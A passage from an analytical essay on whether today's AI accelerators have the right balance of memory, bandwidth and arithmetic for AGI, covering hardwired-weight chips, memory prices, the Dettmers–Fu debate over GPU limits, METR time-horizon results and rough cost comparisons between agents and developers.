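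A more extreme approach is to make the weights part of the chip's wiring. In February 2026 the startup Taalas presented a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into it. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second for each user and let the public try it through a chatbot. The company had compressed the weights to between 3 and 6 bits each and admitted that this made the answers worse. A new model needs a new chip, although Taalas says it has to change only two layers of the design. This approach could suit a finished AGI that many people wanted to use unchanged, but the AGI couldn't learn by changing its main weights.

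Stacking memory on top of the processor is the most conservative idea. AMD has sold processors with an extra layer of SRAM since 2022, joining the two chips face to face through thousands of copper contacts. Larger versions for AI accelerators are still only planned. Xie and colleagues say that Nvidia intends to stack SRAM on a future Groq chip, and that Cerebras has shown a concept for bonding a whole wafer of DRAM to its own. The added DRAM would fix the Cerebras wafer's worst shortage, which is memory, but Xie and colleagues doubt the timetable because wafers expand as they heat up and any misalignment could ruin both.

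### What memory prices show

Buyers are willing to pay for memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and that nearly half of this is high-bandwidth memory, which costs much more than the processor dies. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main makers of DRAM, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers to supply more to AI customers. In February 2026 the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would nearly double within a single quarter. The rise affected even Cerebras, adding about $100,000 to the cost of parts for each CS-3, whose helper computer has 6 TB of ordinary memory.

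People also pay for speed. According to Xie and colleagues, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generated text 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis was spending 80% of its AI budget on that mode in April 2026.

High memory prices don't prove that today's machines have too little memory and bandwidth, because a price reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers, given what they already have and how much suppliers can make. Memory makers take years to build factories, so a sudden rise in demand pushes up prices even if the ratio in each machine is sensible. Much of the demand is also for capacity, to hold more users' caches and longer texts, so it is weak evidence of a bandwidth shortage. And an accelerator maker with large profit margins can absorb expensive memory. Even if memory is half the cost of making a B200, that is perhaps a tenth of the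 selling price.

A machine is adequate for AGI if it reaches some threshold, and an operator whose machine is far above that threshold could still pay for more memory to serve more customers. Low prices wouldn't show whether a machine is adequate either, since nobody can yet buy hardware for an algorithm that doesn't exist.

### Have the rivals had a fair test?

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks lost out for decades because processors ran them badly, even though researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same work with a handful of GPUs, which were originally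 developed for video games.

The same thing may be happening to models that would run best on a wafer or a neuromorphic chip, since researchers mostly pursue models that suit GPUs. Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, found in 2019 that capsule networks, a proposed alternative for recognising images, ran poorly on accelerators because engineers had tuned the hardware and its software for a few standard operations. When a different kind of machine runs today's models only a few times faster than a GPU, the comparison favours the GPU, because those are the models that suit it.

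This is a good objection to treating GPUs' success as proof that their ratios are right, but a weaker defence of any particular rival. Generating tokens for one user needs about as much memory bandwidth per calculation as any program does, so it is a test that favours Cerebras and Groq. They beat GPUs on it by a factor of several, rather than a thousand. The cortical microcircuit model was not designed around GPUs, yet a V100 GPU still clearly outperformed the SpiNNaker results from the same year.

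Developers have barely begun to design models around the wafer's strengths, which would be a fairer test. Xie, Nanos and Kan expect them to start, and OpenAI's purchases give it a reason to. A model that rewrote its own weights after every experience would be a better test still, because a GPU's balance is worst for that job and Byrnes thinks an AGI's hardware would need to do it. If such a model learned much better than a transformer of similar cost, today's ratios would look like an obstacle. Nobody has yet published one at a large enough scale for the comparison to mean much.

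## What the abilities of current AI systems show

Current AI systems show what GPUs can achieve with existing algorithms, though GPUs may be badly proportioned for an algorithm that nobody has written yet. In December 2025 two computer scientists who specialise in making neural networks run efficiently disagreed in public about how much more GPUs could deliver. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thought the hardware was close to its limit, while Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, thought developers were using only a small part of its capacity.

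### Dettmers's case

Dettmers divides computing into bringing distant pieces of information together and combining them. Smaller transistors mostly help with the combining. He gives the example of a processor's caches, which all use the same kind of memory, though the larger ones are slower because their data has further to travel. He thinks an engineer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but could not supply it with data.

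He also thinks the transformer is close to the best possible design for machines with this limit, because attention is about the simplest way to gather distant information and the rest of each layer is about the simplest way to combine it. He therefore doesn't expect a much better architecture to make up for stagnant hardware.

By his account, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. The gains since then came from features that engineers could add only once, such as tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit arithmetic. He concluded from his own research on low-precision models that further changes of number format would only trade off memory against speed. He expected gains from better arrangement of whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

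The forecast also depends on Dettmers's belief that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, they offset this growth, so developers got steady progress by increasing their spending steadily. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially to keep up the same progress, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

The title of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* makes a stronger claim than the essay's hardware argument supports. The essay defines AGI to include physical work, which it describes as the largest sector of the economy, so a system that could do the full range of intellectual work would still fall short. The main reason it gives for expecting little from robots is that data about the physical world is too expensive to collect, which would be just as true if GPUs had a hundred times the bandwidth.

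The one new generation of chips since then is mixed evidence on Dettmers's claim. Nvidia's Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the B200 and 3.5 times its 4-bit speed, without a new number format. But Dettmers had made an exception for better high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and his claim was about performance per dollar, which is harder to judge now that memory prices have risen so much.

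### Idle arithmetic

According to Together AI's summary, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Fu replied that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak FLOP/s, and that utilisation is often below 10% when running models. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 were a lagging indicator, because developers had trained them on older hardware and were only beginning to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

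DeepSeek's own figure of 39% to 44% is a share of the 16-bit peak. As a share of the 8-bit peak, it is 20% to 22%, so it probably describes the same thing as Fu's figure.

Even perfect software could speed up such a training run only fivefold. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so the spare capacity Fu describes equals at most one year of growth. There is more room for improvement when running models, where raising the share of capacity used from 5% to 50% would be a tenfold gain.

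#### Wasteful software or too little bandwidth?

Fu treats idle arithmetic units as capacity that better programs could use. But too little bandwidth would also leave these units idle, because they would be waiting for data. By the roofline formula, an H100 serving 15 people at once with short texts can reach only about 5% of its peak 8-bit speed, however good its software is.

An engineer could find out whether memory bandwidth is limiting a program by measuring how much of it the program uses. If the chip runs at 5% of its peak arithmetic speed and 90% of its peak bandwidth, bandwidth is the limit, and a better program would have to fetch less data for each result. If the chip is using only 30% of its peak bandwidth, the program is wasteful or the chip is waiting for messages from other chips.

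Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips would be a good test of whether memory bandwidth limits a program's speed. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 43% more memory bandwidth. A program limited only by bandwidth should run 43% faster on the H200, while one that loses time elsewhere should gain much less. The test would have to use the same batch size on both chips, because the H200 also has more memory and could otherwise serve more users at once.

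Some of the gains so far support Fu's view. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that using separate GPUs to read prompts and write answers makes much better use of both arithmetic and bandwidth, with no change in the peak of either. But someone who thinks bandwidth is short would also expect this gain, since the two jobs need different ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth.

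In *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argues that the largest gains come from designing the model, its software and the chip together, so that several twofold improvements multiply. DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100), and Google's TPUs run the same model poorly. On this view, utilisation mostly measures how well a particular model suits a particular chip.

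Fu's reading seems to fit training better, where each weight a chip fetches is used for thousands of tokens and much of the lost time is spent on communication and waiting for other chips. When a model writes answers one token at a time, low utilisation is mainly what one would expect from the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth.

When Fu and Dettmers debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* in January 2026, they agreed more about how useful AI agents are than about hardware. Fu said agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used. He considered writing them the hardest test of a programmer. Dettmers had written that month that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

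### What AI systems could do by November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long each task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. This length reflects how hard a task is for a person, and the agent may take much less time.

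In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled around every 7 months, according to METR (2026).

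Horizons have grown faster than informed people expected. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that by March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the human times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any of its reanalyses.

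A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't mean the system is ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains all lie in the harder range.

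These results fit Fu's forecast better than Dettmers's, although the two years Dettmers allowed for scaling run until December 2027. He had suggested that progress might be reaching a plateau, but it sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

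Better-balanced chips can't explain the acceleration. Nvidia's Rubin system, which has more bandwidth relative to its 16-bit arithmetic speed than the previous generation, shipped only in November. Memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold every two years over the long run, according to Gholami and colleagues, while time horizons grew more than twentyfold in twenty months.

Today's ratios are adequate to make the abilities in METR's tests feasible. Companies trained and ran the tested models on accelerators whose ratios critics consider poor, and the models can complete about half of a set of software tasks that would each take a skilled person more than three working days. This sets a minimum for what such hardware can do, but it doesn't show that the hardware could do everything a capable person can.

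### Everyday work is harder than the tests

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading a horizon as the length of job an AI system could take over. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. The people METR times also start with no knowledge of the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so an employee who had worked on it for a year would be much quicker.

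OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of agents, which is closer to ordinary work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Two months later, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, around a tenth of METR's figure.

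The gap is wider if users need the agent to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolation is probably too high, since METR measured about 27 hours at only 50% success, but even a much lower benchmark figure would leave a large gap. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses.

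METR's update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Bandwidth probably does not explain these failures, because the models that fail run on the same chips as the ones that succeed, and writing a token of philosophy takes as many operations and moves as many bytes as writing a token of code. Training is a more natural explanation. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has produced the gains in coding and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction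 was a good choice, so models get much less feedback to learn from.

More hardware might still help indirectly if judgment turns out to need much larger models or far longer practice. But that would be a general shortage of computing and wouldn't show that the ratios are wrong.

### Speed and cost compared with a person

When an agent completes one of METR's tasks, it is typically several times faster than a person would be. According to METR, this is because agents take fewer steps, since they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less, and because many of them write code faster than engineers do. For work of this kind, a single system running on ordinary accelerators is already faster than a person.

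METR has also studied people and agents working together. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study was a small pilot, but it directly tested the job that matters to Fu, getting more out of a given chip.

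Dettmers timed himself on email, a task where agents didn't help. He takes about a minute to read an email and half a minute to answer it. With an agent, he still had to find and read its draft, which took 10 to 30 seconds, and he often spent another minute correcting it. After spending more than 100 hours building an email system around agents, he found that Gmail was faster. He spent nearly all the time reading and editing, so a chip with unlimited bandwidth would have saved him almost no time.

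A rough calculation shows how this affects cost. Suppose an American software developer earns $65 an hour, so a task that takes eight hours costs $520. An AI system with its own unique weights, about as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need ten H100s at $20 an hour. If it works three times as fast as the developer, each attempt takes 2 hours 40 minutes and costs $53. Add an hour of the developer's time to check the result, at $65, and assume that half of the attempts succeed:

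cost per finished task = ($53 + $65) ÷ 0.5 = $236

That is less than half of what the developer would cost. If a better-balanced machine halved the cost of the hardware, the total would fall to about $183. If many users shared the model's weights, the hardware might cost a fortieth as much, or $1.33 per attempt. The total would then be about $133, and halving the hardware cost would save little more than a dollar. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth therefore noticeably affects cost only when users can't share the system's weights.

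The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. If the AI succeeds one time in ten, the system with unique weights costs $1,180 per finished task, more than twice what the developer costs. A mind that needed a stored byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need over a hundred times as much memory as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Running it on 1,250 H100s would cost $2,500 an hour.

Dettmers thinks the advantage of sharing could shrink, because better software would let anyone run a model with about 300 billion weights as efficiently as OpenAI and Anthropic run theirs. He gives no details, and the processor would still have to read the weights from memory for every token.

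### What could be holding back the missing abilities

Current systems still lack some abilities that a capable person has, and critics of today's hardware are most likely to be right about these abilities.

People can learn from little experience. If Cannell is right that they manage this because they have so many synapses, memory capacity is the obstacle to AI systems doing the same. None of the 2026 results tests this explanation, because developers still train on as much text as they can get.

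Current models also generally lack the ability to keep learning during use. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an agent that needs to remember a project keeps notes or rereads its history. METR's tasks barely test this ability, since people with no background knowledge can do them. In a real job, an employee spends months building up knowledge that a model has to be given again each time, which may partly explain why agents do so much worse on companies' own work.

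Dettmers himself has provided evidence that ordinary GPUs can put this sort of knowledge into a model's weights. In January 2026 his group released SERA, a method for adapting a model to one organisation's private code. A larger "teacher" model makes thousands of attempts at improving the code, and a model with 32 billion weights trains on records of these attempts. Producing 7,000 records takes 19 GPU-days, which would cost about $900 at $2 per GPU-hour, or roughly two days of a developer's pay. The smaller model then does as well as its teacher on that code, and with enough records it does better.

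However, SERA learns from thousands of examples in large batches, which suits GPUs. It is not designed to learn from a single mistake, as a person can.

His earlier work shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it. He started from an open model with 8 billion weights that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing bugs in real programs. Reading its attempts, he noticed that it often misspelled function names when looking them up. Software that matched each misspelled name to the nearest real one raised the score to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands always ended properly raised it to 14%, and further corrections raised it to 24%, almost equal to the 25% scored by GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI. None of these changes required a different chip, yet an observer who had seen only the first score could easily have concluded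 that the model was too small for the task.

Robots have to react quickly to physical events. A controller that corrects a robot's movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. In that time an RTX 4090 can read 20 GB from memory, so it could run a model with up to about 20 billion one-byte weights, if each correction needs only one pass through the model. Long chains of reasoning would be far too slow, but the robot could leave planning to a larger model that ran less often. Bandwidth therefore doesn't rule out a fast controller, though it limits its size. The shortage of data that Dettmers describes looks like the more immediate problem.

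If hardware ratios were the only obstacle to continual learning, researchers could already demonstrate an algorithm that learns as well as a person from one experience at a time, even if they had to run it at a hundredth of human speed. Nobody appears to have published such a demonstration at the scale of a leading model, which suggests that researchers don't yet have the algorithm.

Hooker's argument about the hardware lottery makes this less conclusive. Researchers test ideas by running many experiments, and they will run far fewer on an idea that takes a hundred times as long to test. A poor ratio could therefore delay the discovery of an algorithm even if the finished system would run acceptably on the same machine. Quicker experiments on smaller networks would reduce this problem, as would lending researchers time on the wafers and Groq racks that companies now use to serve customers.
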